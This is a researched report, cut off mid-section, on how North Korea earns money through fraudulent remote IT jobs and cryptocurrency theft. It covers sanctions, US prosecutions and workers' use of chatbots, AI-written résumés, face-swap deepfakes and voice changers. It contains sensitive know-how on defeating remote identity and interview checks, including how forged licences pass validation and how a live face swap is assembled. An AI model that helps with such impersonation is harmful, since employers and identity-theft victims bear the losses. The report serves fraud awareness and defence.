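# How Sanctioned States Use AI to Raise Illicit Revenue, and What Export Controls Can Do About It

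## How do sanctioned states earn money from remote jobs and stolen cryptocurrency?

North Korea, formally the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), is under some of the tightest sanctions in the world. Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with, paying or supplying a named state, person or company. The United Nations, the United States and others imposed them in response to the country's nuclear and missile programmes, cutting off most of the trade that had brought in foreign money. The government has since come to rely on two sources of income that don't require shipping goods. It places programmers in remote jobs abroad under false or borrowed identities and keeps most of their pay, and it steals cryptocurrency, digital money whose ownership is recorded on shared public ledgers called blockchains. Since about 2023, the people behind both schemes have used generative AI tools that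 anyone can subscribe to or download, which produce text, images, speech or code on request. Iran and Russia are also under heavy sanctions, but most published investigations of these two schemes concern North Korea.

### Why North Korea is short of foreign money

A country that buys foreign fuel or machine parts has to pay in hard currency, meaning dollars, euros, yuan or other money that foreign sellers accept. It normally earns that money by exporting, and in 2017 the UN Security Council banned North Korea's exports almost sector by sector. Resolution 2371, in August, banned its sales of coal, iron, lead and seafood. Coal had been the country's largest source of external revenue, according to *United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, 2375* (2017), a legal commentary from the American Society of International Law. The resolution also barred foreign firms from opening new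 joint ventures with North Korean partners without UN approval, according to *North Korea*, Uppsala University's chronology of the sanctions.

In December 2017 the Council tightened its sanctions with *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, which banned North Korean exports of food, machinery, electrical equipment, stone, timber and ships. The resolution also forbade other countries to sell North Korea industrial machinery, vehicles or metals, and capped the country's imports at 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 barrels of refined products a year. Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* also lists asset freezes and bans on textiles and luxury goods.

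For years North Korea also earned money by sending restaurant and construction workers abroad, often to China and Russia, and taking most of their earnings. Resolution 2397 gave every UN member 24 months, until December 2019, to send home the North Koreans earning income in its jurisdiction. Banks are also wary because the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, keeps North Korea on its blacklist and asks all countries to take countermeasures.

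Enforcement has weakened since then. A UN Panel of Experts investigated breaches and published its findings until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024. That October, Japan, South Korea and the United States launched a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team.

Even with good monitoring, these rules work best on things an official can inspect, such as a ship's hold, a work visa, or a bank transfer under a North Korean name. A programmer in Pyongyang who writes code for a company in Ohio never crosses a border, so there is no border check and no host government that can send them home.

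### How an IT worker scheme runs

The most detailed account of the teams is *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* (2026), by Flare, a security company that monitors criminal activity online, and X-Force, IBM's security research unit. They examined spreadsheets, slide decks, internal messages and browsing histories from computers they judge to belong to North Korean workers. They do not disclose how they got the material, so outsiders cannot check how typical it is, and one of the messages they reproduce dates from July 2023. But much of the material is the workers' own paperwork, which makes it better evidence of their daily routine than anything an employer could reconstruct afterwards.

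North Korea selects children for this work at about middle-school age, choosing those with a talent for mathematics and science, and trains them through elite institutions such as Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University. Graduates join teams under many parts of the state. Earlier public reports have tied teams to the Ministry of National Defense and the Munitions Industry Department, among others, but Flare and IBM X-Force could not establish whether anyone coordinates them. According to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued in July with the State Department and ten allied governments, many of the workers are based in North Korea, China or Russia, and some in South-East Asia or Africa.

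Teams divide work much as a staffing agency would. Recruiters screen candidates and pass interview recordings to managers. Managers create identities, apply for jobs and assign new hires to existing profiles. Programmers do the jobs, though their role overlaps with the managers'. Some candidates are not North Korean and may not know who is hiring them. In the recorded interviews, a recruiter describes the employer as an "early-stage stealth startup" and offers the candidate an American identity to work under. Several candidates sound confused by the offer. Flare's follow-up, *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits*, documents teams recruiting Iranians.

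The last role belongs to people outside North Korea who lend an identity, host a laptop, receive pay or launder money. The FBI and its partners call them facilitators. (Flare and IBM X-Force use "facilitator" for the managers inside the operation and call the outsiders "collaborators" or "brokers", which can confuse anyone reading the two side by side.)

The teams log each member's hours to the second in timesheets and rank members by their average. The worker ranked first averaged about 14 hours, and the one ranked twenty-first averaged about 11. The researchers also found visits to an internal website, "RB Site", on many of the machines. The site had pages for registering computers and a page titled "payment address". The researchers think, with moderate confidence, that RB stands for Ryonbong, a trading company under US sanctions for its role in weapons procurement.

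To get a job, a worker first needs an identity. For small freelance contracts, an invented person may be enough, with an email address, a profile photo and accounts on freelance marketplaces and GitHub, the site where programmers publish their code. Workers often fill the GitHub page with other people's projects. Because the marketplaces increasingly ask for identity documents and bank details, teams also buy verified accounts or rent them for a share of the income. A salaried job usually requires a real person's name and papers. Sometimes that person has sold or lent them, and sometimes they were stolen, but the researchers often could not tell which.

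The teams then apply for work in bulk. Freelancers in the documents bid on 80 to 1,000 projects a month and won about ten, at an average of $200 to $1,000 each, or roughly $2,000 to $10,000 a month. For salaried jobs, a manager might send 30 to 120 or more applications a day, and hired assistants sometimes send more. Each résumé combines a real name with an invented career. Teams look up how a supposed former employer formats its email addresses to write convincing reference letters from it.

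The worker or a stand-in attends the interview under the false name. The FBI and its partners report growing use of stand-ins, who also open accounts and occasionally meet the client in person to build trust.

Once an offer arrives, the facilitator handles the steps that nobody in Pyongyang can. The facilitator passes the background check, takes a drug test if the employer wants one, completes the form that proves a right to work in the United States, and supplies bank and tax details. The employer then mails a company laptop to the facilitator's address. Investigators call a group of these laptops, kept running for workers abroad, a laptop farm. The worker operates the laptop over a remote connection, so the activity appears to the employer's systems to come from an American home.

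The workers usually do the jobs they were hired for, reading tickets, writing code and posting daily updates for pay. Web agencies are popular targets because an agency gives its developers accounts in its clients' systems as well as its own. Some teams steal data or cryptocurrency, or extort employers, but Flare and IBM X-Force conclude that earning wages is the overriding motive.

Pay goes to a bank account held by the facilitator or another third party, who keeps a fee and forwards the rest abroad. Workers also ask for payment through money transfer services or in cryptocurrency. Flare's *North Korean IT Worker Employment Fraud* (2026), a shorter summary of the joint research, describes the facilitator's fee as a share of the salary. The state then takes most of the wages, according to the US Treasury, as Reuters reported in *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses*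 (2026). On 28 October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned the First Financial and Technical Development Center, an organisation in this business, together with workers and facilitators in North Korea and Russia.

Few of these jobs last. After some weeks or months, a manager notices that the new hire struggles with tools listed on the résumé or avoids video calls. Human resources issues a warning, and the company later dismisses the worker, who then messages the facilitator about posting the laptop back and collecting the last pay cheque. The worker moves to another identity and starts again. Teams plan for this and never stop applying for jobs, so sacking one worker does the operation little harm.

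The whole scheme brings North Korea an estimated $800 million a year, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's advice to employers (2026).

### How a cryptocurrency theft runs

A blockchain, rather than the wallet itself, records how much cryptocurrency belongs to each address. The network will move that balance on any instruction signed with the address's private key, a secret number. No bank checks the payment or can reverse it. Anyone who obtains the key, or gets its rightful holder to sign the wrong instruction, can therefore take the money.

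Cryptocurrency thieves look first for large sums. Exchanges, the companies where people buy and sell cryptocurrency, keep some of their customers' funds in "hot" wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that withdrawals are quick. In 2025, North Korean hackers concentrated on large centralised companies of this kind, according to Andrew Fierman of the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis in The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*.

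Hackers can steal cryptocurrency by attacking code or deceiving staff. Many decentralised finance (DeFi) services run as programs on a blockchain instead of through a company, and a flaw in such a program can let an outsider withdraw or create money. Binance, the world's largest exchange, was hit by a broadly similar attack in 2022. A hacker whom reports did not identify created 2 million of its BNB tokens, worth about $570 million, and got away with over $100 million. North Korea more often uses deception. Its hackers pose as recruiters, invite an engineer to a job interview and persuade the engineer to open a file or install a program that gives them control of the computer. Fierman says North Korean IT workers hired by cryptocurrency firms have also stolen information that hackers used later, or left hidden ways into the firms' systems.

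The theft from Binance on 29 October 2026, the largest cryptocurrency theft in history, had most of these elements. According to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026), the FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that also took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. North Korea denies responsibility.

*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance's investigators trace the theft to June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. The security team spotted it and replaced the machine, but the intruders had already learned a good deal about the engineer and the rest of the development team. Greig also reports that Binance blocked 57 other North Korean attempts during the year, some of them fake job interviews. The company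 had at first blamed a single engineer's laptop, and its account may change again because the attackers destroyed many of their traces.

Attackers stole roughly $6.4 billion from Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. Binance says no private key leaked, according to *The Binance breach came through a laptop, not a smart contract* (Chowdhary, 2026). The attackers seem to have reached the systems that approve withdrawals and obtained valid signatures from them. About a day and a half before the theft, they funded the operation with small sums from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. They also tested their code on a spare wallet first, according to the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, which reconstructed the sequence for Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. On the Ethereum blockchain, signed authorisations allowed one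 of Binance's hot wallets to run the attackers' program, which emptied it. On other blockchains, the money left in what looked like ordinary signed transfers.

The thieves had trouble keeping the money because billions of dollars of it was in stablecoins, tokens that issuers promise to redeem for a dollar each but can also freeze. They hurried to swap these for bitcoin and ether (Ethereum's own currency), which have no issuer. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that in their hurry they gave up $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether, a loss of about an eighth. Freezes began at 5:14 p.m. Eastern Time, less than an hour after Chainalysis saw the first funds leave. Issuers and the overseers of one blockchain eventually froze nearly $2.7 billion.

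The holders must convert the remaining cryptocurrency into spendable money. They split it into small amounts and move it across blockchains and through services that do not ask customers for identification. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions within days of the theft. At the end of this process, professional launderers, many of them Chinese-speaking, pay out in ordinary currency. Michael Barnhart, who studies North Korean hackers at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor sells its takings to such launderers almost at once, for a lump sum or a percentage. The buyers then carry the risk of a freeze. If Barnhart is right, the state gets its money early but at a discount. Freezes imposed weeks later would hurt the launderers first, and would affect Pyongyang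 only if launderers offered less for later thefts.

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts at $7.4 billion for 2026 through the end of October. The Binance theft accounts for more than four fifths of that, so the figure is a poor guide to an ordinary year. It also measures victims' losses, which are larger than North Korea's income because some of the money is frozen and launderers take a cut.

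### Sanctions, export controls and the embargo

Sanctions forbid dealings with a particular person, company or state, while export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to a foreign country or person. The two often work together. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the main export controls on commercial goods. OFAC's *North Korea Sanctions Regulations* (2024) allow the transactions that go with an export, such as taking payment, once Commerce has authorised the export.

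The US Commerce Department has required a licence to export nearly anything to North Korea since January 2007, in response to the country's missile launches of July 2006 and its nuclear test that October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current rule, *§ 746.4 North Korea*, covers every item subject to US export rules except food and medicines that appear on no control list. An ordinary office laptop needs a licence just as a data-centre chip does. The rule also covers re-exports, such as when a trader in a third country sends an American product on to North Korea.

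A licence requirement is less strict than an outright ban. The bureau's guidance page, *North Korea export controls*, sets a general policy of approving humanitarian goods, refusing arms, luxury goods and anything useful to the nuclear and missile programmes, and reviewing everything else case by case. In practice this is close to a total embargo. The UN also bans the sale of industrial machinery to North Korea, including products that aren't American, and the customs chapters named in that ban include computers and integrated circuits.

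The United States already prohibits exports to North Korea, but it is unclear whether anyone can enforce the prohibition and how much of what the two schemes use it covers. An employer who sends a laptop to a facilitator believes it is going to a new colleague at an American address, so the employer has no reason to think about an export licence. A worker living in China can buy a computer in a shop.

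AI widens the mismatch. Governments have aimed their AI export policy at scarce technology, chiefly the most advanced chips and, to a lesser degree, the most capable models, but the workers whose browsing histories Flare and IBM X-Force studied relied on Google Translate and ChatGPT. A licence rule requires somebody to check who the buyer is, for example at a border or a sales desk, and it is not obvious where that check would happen for a free translation website or a chatbot account in another person's name.

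## What do the criminal cases show?

Most people who run IT worker schemes live beyond the reach of American police, so US prosecutors have mainly gone after facilitators. By early May 2026 they had won eight sentences in five months against people who hosted laptops in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. These cases provide the firmest public figures on what the schemes earn, since several rest on guilty pleas, but they contain almost nothing about AI.

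### The main prosecutions

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Litchfield Park, Arizona. The workers she helped used 68 stolen American identities to get jobs at 309 US companies, among them a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and one of the largest television networks, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). When agents searched the house in October 2023, they seized more than 90 laptops, stored with notes on the company and identity linked to each. She had already posted 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Employers paid wages into her bank accounts or sent payroll cheques in the stolen names, and she passed the money on overseas.

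The scheme brought in $17.1 million. Chapman earned $176,850, about 1% of that, and said she did not know she was helping North Koreans (Gerut, 2025). She pleaded guilty in February 2025, and that July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

The case that best shows how the IT workers are managed is in St. Louis, where a grand jury indicted 14 North Koreans in December 2024. The charges are still allegations. The defendants worked for two North Korean-controlled companies, Yanbian Silverstar in China and Volasys Silverstar in Russia, which together employed at least 130 IT workers. According to the Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted*, the group took in at least $88 million over about six years. Superiors ordered some workers to earn at least $10,000 a month and ran "socialism competitions" with prizes for the top earners. Some workers stole source code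 and threatened to publish it unless their employers paid. One employer refused, and the worker's leak cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, pleaded guilty to a similar scheme. According to the Justice Department, the group misused the identities of more than 80 Americans from about 2021 until October 2024 and placed workers at more than 100 companies, one of which lost controlled military data to the worker it hired. Bloomberg Law's *Feds Want 96 Months for Man Behind North Korean IT Worker Scheme* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the court Zhenxing Wang's actions had enriched North Korea by more than $5 million. In April 2026 the two men received sentences of 108 and 92 months.

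The newest large case is an Ohio indictment that the Justice Department (2026) announced on 13 October along with a series of raids in Texas. The 14 defendants are two Americans, whom the FBI has arrested, ten people in China and two people whose names remain under seal. Prosecutors allege that North Korean workers held jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and July 2025 and earned about $3 million. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) adds that the group allegedly filed false employment records in the names of more than 25 identity theft victims. An uncharged Ohio man whom prosecutors call a co-conspirator allegedly kept about two dozen company laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names.

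In Texas, FBI agents went to more than 40 homes between 21 and 25 September and seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices. Some coverage treats this action and the $3 million case as one, but they may involve different networks. The Justice Department did not answer when Greig (2026), reporting for *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, asked whether they were linked.

The table adds three smaller cases. Erick Prince supplied "certified" IT workers to employers through his own company. Matthew Knoot hosted laptops in Nashville. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities. Revenue per company is revenue divided by the number of companies, using the two columns before it.

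| Case | Dates of conduct | Identities | Companies | Revenue | Revenue per company | AI use described in official announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, Arizona | October 2020 to 2023 | 68 | 309 in the US, 2 abroad | $17.1 million | about $55,000 | None |
| 14 North Koreans, Missouri (allegations) | about six years | no count | no count | at least $88 million | unknown | None |
| Kejia and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | 2021 to October 2024 | over 80 | over 100 | over $5 million | about $50,000 | None |
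| Ohio indictment (allegations) | 2019 to July 2025 | over 25 | over 70 | about $3 million | about $43,000 | None |
| Prince and others, Florida | June 2020 to August 2024 | no count | over 64 | over $943,000 | about $15,000 | None |
| Knoot, Tennessee | July 2022 to August 2023 | 1 | at least 4 | over $250,000 | about $62,000 | None |
| Didenko, District of Columbia | 2021 to May 2024 | up to 871 | 40 | hundreds of thousands | under $25,000 | None |

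The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. For example, CyberScoop reported that Didenko sent a computer to Chapman's laptop farm in late 2023 at a customer's request.

Early figures can also be far too low. When prosecutors unsealed the Chapman indictment in May 2024, they cited 60 identities and nearly $7 million in revenue, according to Good Morning America. By her sentencing 14 months later, the revenue figure had more than doubled. The $3 million figure in the Ohio case comes from the same early stage.

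### What revenue per company can tell us

Chapman's network took in an average of about $55,000 per company, compared with about $50,000 in the Wang case and about $43,000 in the Ohio case. At the $10,000 a month that the Silverstar managers demanded, those sums equal four to six months' pay, which fits the short stints that Flare and IBM X-Force found in the workers' own files.

The average gives equal weight to a company that employed a worker for a week and one that paid for years. The Justice Department says some Silverstar workers drew hundreds of thousands of dollars from a single employer. Prosecutors usually give both the revenue and the number of companies as minimums. The revenue is also what employers paid, before facilitators and launderers took their cut. Prince's figure of $15,000 could mean that his workers lost their jobs sooner, or only that prosecutors counted companies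 more broadly.

The figure also does not measure employers' losses. Knoot's four companies spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, twice what they had paid in wages. In Prince's case, the clean-up cost more than $1 million, also more than the wages paid.

Revenue per company can't show the effect of AI, even roughly, because each figure averages over years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Revenue per company also wouldn't change if a chatbot let each worker hold three jobs instead of one, although revenue per worker would triple.

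Only the Silverstar case includes a sizeable count of workers. Dividing $88 million by 130 workers and six years gives about $113,000 per worker per year, or $9,400 a month, just under the quota. About four of the six years came before ChatGPT, even if the period ran right up to the indictment, so this is the closest figure in the court papers to a baseline for earnings without generative AI. The baseline is shaky because both the revenue and the headcount are minimums, and the number of workers probably changed over the period.

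### What the workers needed from other people

In every case with a named facilitator, the workers relied on someone else for an identity, an address in the right country, or a way to receive pay, and usually for all three.

Most of the identities belonged to real people. Didenko managed as many as 871 identities, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. Some people lent theirs willingly. Three men in Georgia, one an active-duty soldier, let workers apply for jobs in their names from 2019 to 2022, and two of them took drug tests for the workers, according to the Justice Department. Workers in the Ohio case also used fabricated documents, so a real person was not always necessary. But US employers report wages to the tax authorities, and that step is much harder to pass with an invented identity. In the Chapman, Knoot and Didenko cases,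 the authorities received false wage reports in the names of real Americans.

The American address mattered because employers mail laptops to their workers. In Knoot's case, employers shipped them to his homes in Nashville, addressed to "Andrew M.", the victim whose identity a worker in China was using. Chapman shipped some devices abroad, so the laptop did not always have to stay in the country, but it still had to arrive at an American address first.

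Chapman used her own bank accounts for the pay. Didenko gave his customers access to money transmitters, companies that let them move funds without opening an account at an American bank. Silverstar's earnings passed through US and Chinese banks to accounts in China.

The scheme depends on willing helpers, who kept a small share of the revenue. Chapman kept about 1%, Knoot about 6% ($15,100), and Prince about 9% ($89,000), while the three Georgia men shared roughly $59,000 of $1.28 million, or under 5%. The risk was out of proportion to the pay, since Knoot and Prince each got 18 months in prison. Still, the scheme seems to be finding recruits. In October 2026, a man from Gainesville, Virginia, who held a top secret clearance pleaded guilty to helping North Korean workers get remote jobs, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme*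 (2026).

AI might help forge a document or coach someone through an interview, but a person still has to sign for a parcel or give a urine sample. Without a facilitator, a network with excellent AI tools could still win small freelance contracts but would struggle to keep a salaried job at an American company.

### Why prosecutors seldom mention AI

None of the Justice Department's announcements of these cases describes a worker or facilitator using AI. SecurityWeek's account of the December 2024 indictment lists "deepfake identities" (faces or voices faked with AI) among the workers' tactics, but the department's release describes stolen identities, paid stand-ins and fake company websites, and doesn't mention deepfakes. In the Wang case, AI comes up only as the business of the defence contractor whose data the worker took.

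The workers in the Silverstar case seem to have done at least some of their work without a chatbot. They built websites for invented employers to support their false careers, and one site still contained the phrase "Nor, moreover, is there anyone who loves pain", from a translation of the Latin that web designers use as filler text. A chatbot could have written a plausible company page in seconds, though the workers may have built the site before they had access to one.

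Still, the lack of references to AI is weak evidence that the workers did not use it, because much of the conduct predates the wide availability of AI tools. The Georgia men's scheme ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and they pleaded guilty three years later. In June 2025 the Justice Department's *Four North Koreans Charged in Nearly $1 Million Cryptocurrency Theft Scheme* described workers who had stolen from cryptocurrency companies that hired them in 2020 and 2021. Even in the more recent Ohio case, 15 months passed between the end of the alleged conduct and the announcement. At that pace, cases about the tools of late 2026 will reach the courts around 2028.

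Prosecutors have little legal reason to mention AI. To prove wire fraud, they have to show a scheme to get money by deception and the use of electronic communications to carry it out. It doesn't matter whether a person or a chatbot wrote a false résumé. The January 2025 indictment of Prince and four others includes charges of fraud, money laundering, false documents and sanctions violations, according to the Justice Department, and none of these charges depends on AI. Press releases also leave out a lot of detail. The Ohio indictment runs to 58 pages, according to IANS's *US busts North Korean IT network, 14 charged* (2026), while the Justice Department's release covers the workers' methods in a paragraph.

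The evidence also tends to come from the facilitator rather than the worker. Investigators search the facilitator's home, where they find employers' laptops, shipping labels and bank statements. The worker's computer, with any record of chatbot use, is in China, Russia or North Korea. A facilitator who is paid to keep laptops switched on may not know how the worker writes cover letters.

The cases come from the United States and mostly involve laptop farms, because the FBI can find and search a house full of other people's laptops. Chapman's network earned around $6 million a year and Silverstar's around $15 million, together less than 3% of the estimated $800 million a year that the whole scheme brings in, so these networks may not be typical. Teams that use AI well might be harder to catch and so be missing from the cases, but clumsy use of AI could also give a team away in an interview.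 Nobody outside the investigations can tell which effect is larger.

Researchers who have watched workers more directly have found them using AI. In June 2026 the security company Nisos reported that it had infiltrated a North Korean cell that used AI in job interviews alongside an American laptop farm (Mascellino, 2026, *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*). The cell's laptop farm was the same kind as those in the court cases, so prosecutors could have charged its American host without learning about the AI.

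Some recent evidence points to limits on what AI can do for the workers. According to the FBI's October 2026 notice, which Greig describes, they still pay Americans to stand in for them on camera, and they increasingly hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the assigned work for a fraction of the salary. If face-swapping software reliably fooled interviewers and chatbots could do the whole job, the workers would have little reason to pay for this help. But a worker with several jobs might well want both a chatbot and a freelancer, and the notice does not report how common either practice is.

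## How does generative AI help operatives get hired and keep their jobs?

Court papers focus on the money and the laptops, so they leave out most of what a worker does at the keyboard. Better evidence comes from AI companies, which can read what their users type, and from researchers who have watched recordings of workers' calls or gained access to their chat groups. Together, these sources cover every stage of a job, from inventing an applicant to collecting the monthly pay. AI now does much of the writing and a good deal of the programming, but the teams still pay people at several of these stages.

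### Inventing an applicant

To apply for a job, an operative needs a name, home town, degree and work history that fit together. In March 2026, Microsoft described workers from a North Korean group it calls Jasper Sleet asking chatbots for lists of names that suit a particular culture and for email addresses in a matching style. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers workers who used its chatbot, Claude, and illustrates their requests with simulated prompts. In one, the user asks which country the name Isabella Martinez suggests and what an Australian phone number looks like. A search engine could have answered both questions. The chatbot mainly saves time, and it helps a worker avoid small mismatches that might make a recruiter suspicious.

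AI saves more labour on the résumé. Jasper Sleet workers give a chatbot job adverts, ask it which skills the employer wants, and adjust their invented careers to fit. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks Claude for a career summary in simple English without "AI terms and verbs", presumably so that the text won't sound machine-written.

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (June 2025) describes a move towards automation. OpenAI had reported in February on workers who used ChatGPT to write fake careers one at a time. By June, some were trying to generate résumés automatically from job descriptions, skill templates and profiles of invented people. According to the full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), they ran scripts in a loop to produce work histories, degrees and references that agreed with one another.

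*PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, published by the security company Recorded Future in August 2026, describes several clusters of workers, probably in China, whom the company observed partly through video the workers recorded themselves. The workers set up a separate custom version of ChatGPT for each invented person, so that every answer fit that person's background. Another custom version wrote senior software engineer résumés to match whatever job advert the worker supplied. The clusters maintained at least 22 invented people. One cluster applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025, and some workers sent 60 or more applications a day.

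Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* (2026) reports that the cell it investigated, which kept a running count of its results, had 22 operatives who sent at least 166,893 applications to US companies in about nine months and received at least 76 job offers. That is about 28 applications a day for each operative and about 2,200 for each offer. AI probably matters more to the quality of the applications than to their number. The managers in Flare and IBM X-Force's files kept up at least that pace, but a worker can now use AI to tailor every application at that speed.

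Operatives also need believable employers for their invented careers. Teams built websites for fake companies before they had AI, sometimes badly; the Silverstar workers left filler text on theirs. AI has made these fakes cheaper and more convincing. In August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that Famous Chollima, its name for the group behind the IT worker scheme, had created entire fake companies with AI-generated websites, GitHub accounts and email systems, according to SiliconANGLE. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that CrowdStrike identified this as the most advanced use of AI in its report.

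Workers also alter photographs and identity documents. In October 2024 Microsoft found a public online folder that held workers' résumés, payment records and pictures, some edited with AI. According to Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025), workers use face-swapping software to put their own faces on stolen identity documents and to turn casual snapshots into professional portraits. The operatives Nisos studied used fraud to get driving licences, probably genuine ones, through state websites, then changed the photograph to match whoever would attend the interview or drug test.

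A forged ID can pass a remote check because most of its details are real. Bhatia's *How Forged Photo IDs Bypass Hiring Verification* describes a suspected North Korean worker whom a company hired for a sales and marketing job in August 2026. The name, date of birth and licence details belonged to a real person, and the identification numbers passed validation. The forger had changed only the portrait and the signature, and no one noticed for 13 days. Bhatia writes for a company that sells deepfake detection, but the case comes from the security firm Huntress. Checking a licence number confirms that its holder exists, but only the photograph links that person to the applicant, and the applicant supplies the photograph.

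Even with AI, operatives still need a real person's details. Nisos found them paying brokers $20 to $200 for each identity package or account. Mass-producing fake documents also leaves traces. Microsoft shows two résumés for different people with versions of the same portrait, and Huntress found fake passports built from a single template, according to Help Net Security's *North Korean remote workers are broadening their job hunt beyond IT*.

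### Answering questions on a live call

In Recorded Future's videos, software transcribes the interviewer's question, and the worker pastes it into ChatGPT and reads the answer aloud. On many occasions workers read the answer word for word even when it was wrong. Recorded Future takes this as a sign of poor English, weak knowledge of the subject, or both. Haste is another possible explanation, since one worker was handling at least four identities at once, and some interviews for one invented person overlapped with work meetings for another.

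OpenAI also found users asking ChatGPT to answer interview questions as they came up and to solve employers' coding tests. Nisos found operatives using software to train their accents before interviews, and Microsoft found workers using voice-changing programs during interviews to sound Western.

This help gets teams many interviews, but the interviews don't go especially well. *Experts uncover another massive North Korean fake IT worker scam network* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the cell's applications led to more than 21,645 interviews. If the count is right, the cell needed about 285 interviews for each offer. The interviews may include automated screenings and several rounds for the same job, so the true ratio per vacancy is probably better. Even so, the success rate is low for applicants who had a chatbot supplying their answers.

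Nisos encountered the cell through one of those failures, when a man applied to the company in June 2025 for a job designing AI systems. According to Nisos (2026), he used a stolen identity and an AI-written résumé and claimed to live in Florida. Mascellino reports that the interviewers exposed him partly by asking about a storm that had never happened. A chatbot is much less help with a false question about recent weather than with textbook questions about software.

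### Changing the face on the screen

A live face swap replaces only the face in a webcam video. The software finds the face in each frame and marks fixed points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the mouth. A neural network trained on many faces then draws a different face in the same position, with the same expression, and the software blends it into the frame. It repeats this many times a second and sends the result to the video-call program in place of the camera's video.

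A remote interviewer will have trouble catching a face swap because everything on the screen comes from a computer the applicant controls. If the licence and the video call both show the same generated face, they will match, even though the interviewer has never seen the real person. Video calls also blur, freeze and lag for innocent reasons, which can help hide the flaws in a mediocre swap.

In April 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how hard a live face swap is for a beginner. One researcher with no experience of image editing and little knowledge of deepfakes used free software, a five-year-old computer with a consumer graphics card from late 2020, an AI search engine for advice, and a website that generates photographs of people who don't exist. In 70 minutes, the researcher had a false face working on live video and could switch between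 several identities. Connecting the altered picture to the video-call software took the longest. With a much more powerful card and a little more time, the team got a sharper and more convincing result.

The swap's tracking faltered during fast head movements, and a hand passing in front of the face distorted the image. Sudden changes in lighting caused visible flaws around the edges of the face, and the lips lagged slightly behind the voice. Unit 42 expected these faults to shrink quickly. It also cites Govind Mittal and colleagues at New York University, who suggest exaggerated expressions as another way to expose a fake.

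The trial measured the effort needed to make a fake, and it shows that cost and skill are no longer barriers. It doesn't show how often a swapped face gets someone a job, because no interviewer judged the fake. The beginner who made it also worked for a security company and was probably more capable than most.

Reports from real interviews don't settle that either. Hackread's *North Korean Hackers Caught on Video Using AI Filters* describes two candidates who used the stolen identities of Mexican engineers and whose face filters visibly failed. Unit 42 describes a Polish AI company that interviewed two deepfake candidates and suspected they were the same person, partly because the second was more at ease with the questions. These cases became public because the companies noticed the fakes, and a successful face swap would have gone unreported.

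Security firms are fairly sure that North Korean workers use live face swaps, but they don't say how often. According to Biometric Update, the security firm ESET found workers using them on video calls to look like the people they were impersonating. CrowdStrike says workers "very likely" use them, because it saw workers pay for premium deepfake subscriptions. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that it had not seen fake voice and video used together first hand. Its 2026 account lists live video fakes among the methods that attackers in general use, but for the North Korean group Jasper Sleet it cites only altered pictures and voice changers.

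According to Unit 42, a face swap lets one worker interview for the same job several times and keeps the worker's real face off wanted posters. *北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (홍, 2026), relaying an NBC News investigation, reports that to counter this, some employers now ask candidates to make various movements on camera or to criticise Kim Jong Un. The teams have responded by sending people from third countries to the interviews.

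Internal reports that Flare obtained describe how a North Korean manager code-named Sea ran a profile for "Jack Long", an invented American programmer, and hired an Iranian developer named Hasan to play him. Sea rewrote Jack Long's résumé to match Hasan's real skills and sent more than 100 applications a day under that name. When a company called back, Hasan took the interview and solved the coding problems. If a hired interviewer failed, the manager watched the recording and gave feedback. Flare counted at least 14 named Iranian recruits, two of whom received formal job offers from American employers.

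One offer letter from August 2024 promised such a recruit $500 a month at first and $2,700 once the team had won a job. Free software can change a face, so teams that pay this much must want something else. The reports suggest they want good spoken English, because several managers turned candidates down for lacking it. A person who can hold a fast, natural conversation about code still does better than a worker who reads from a chatbot, at least on a call where the interviewer can interrupt.

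### On the payroll

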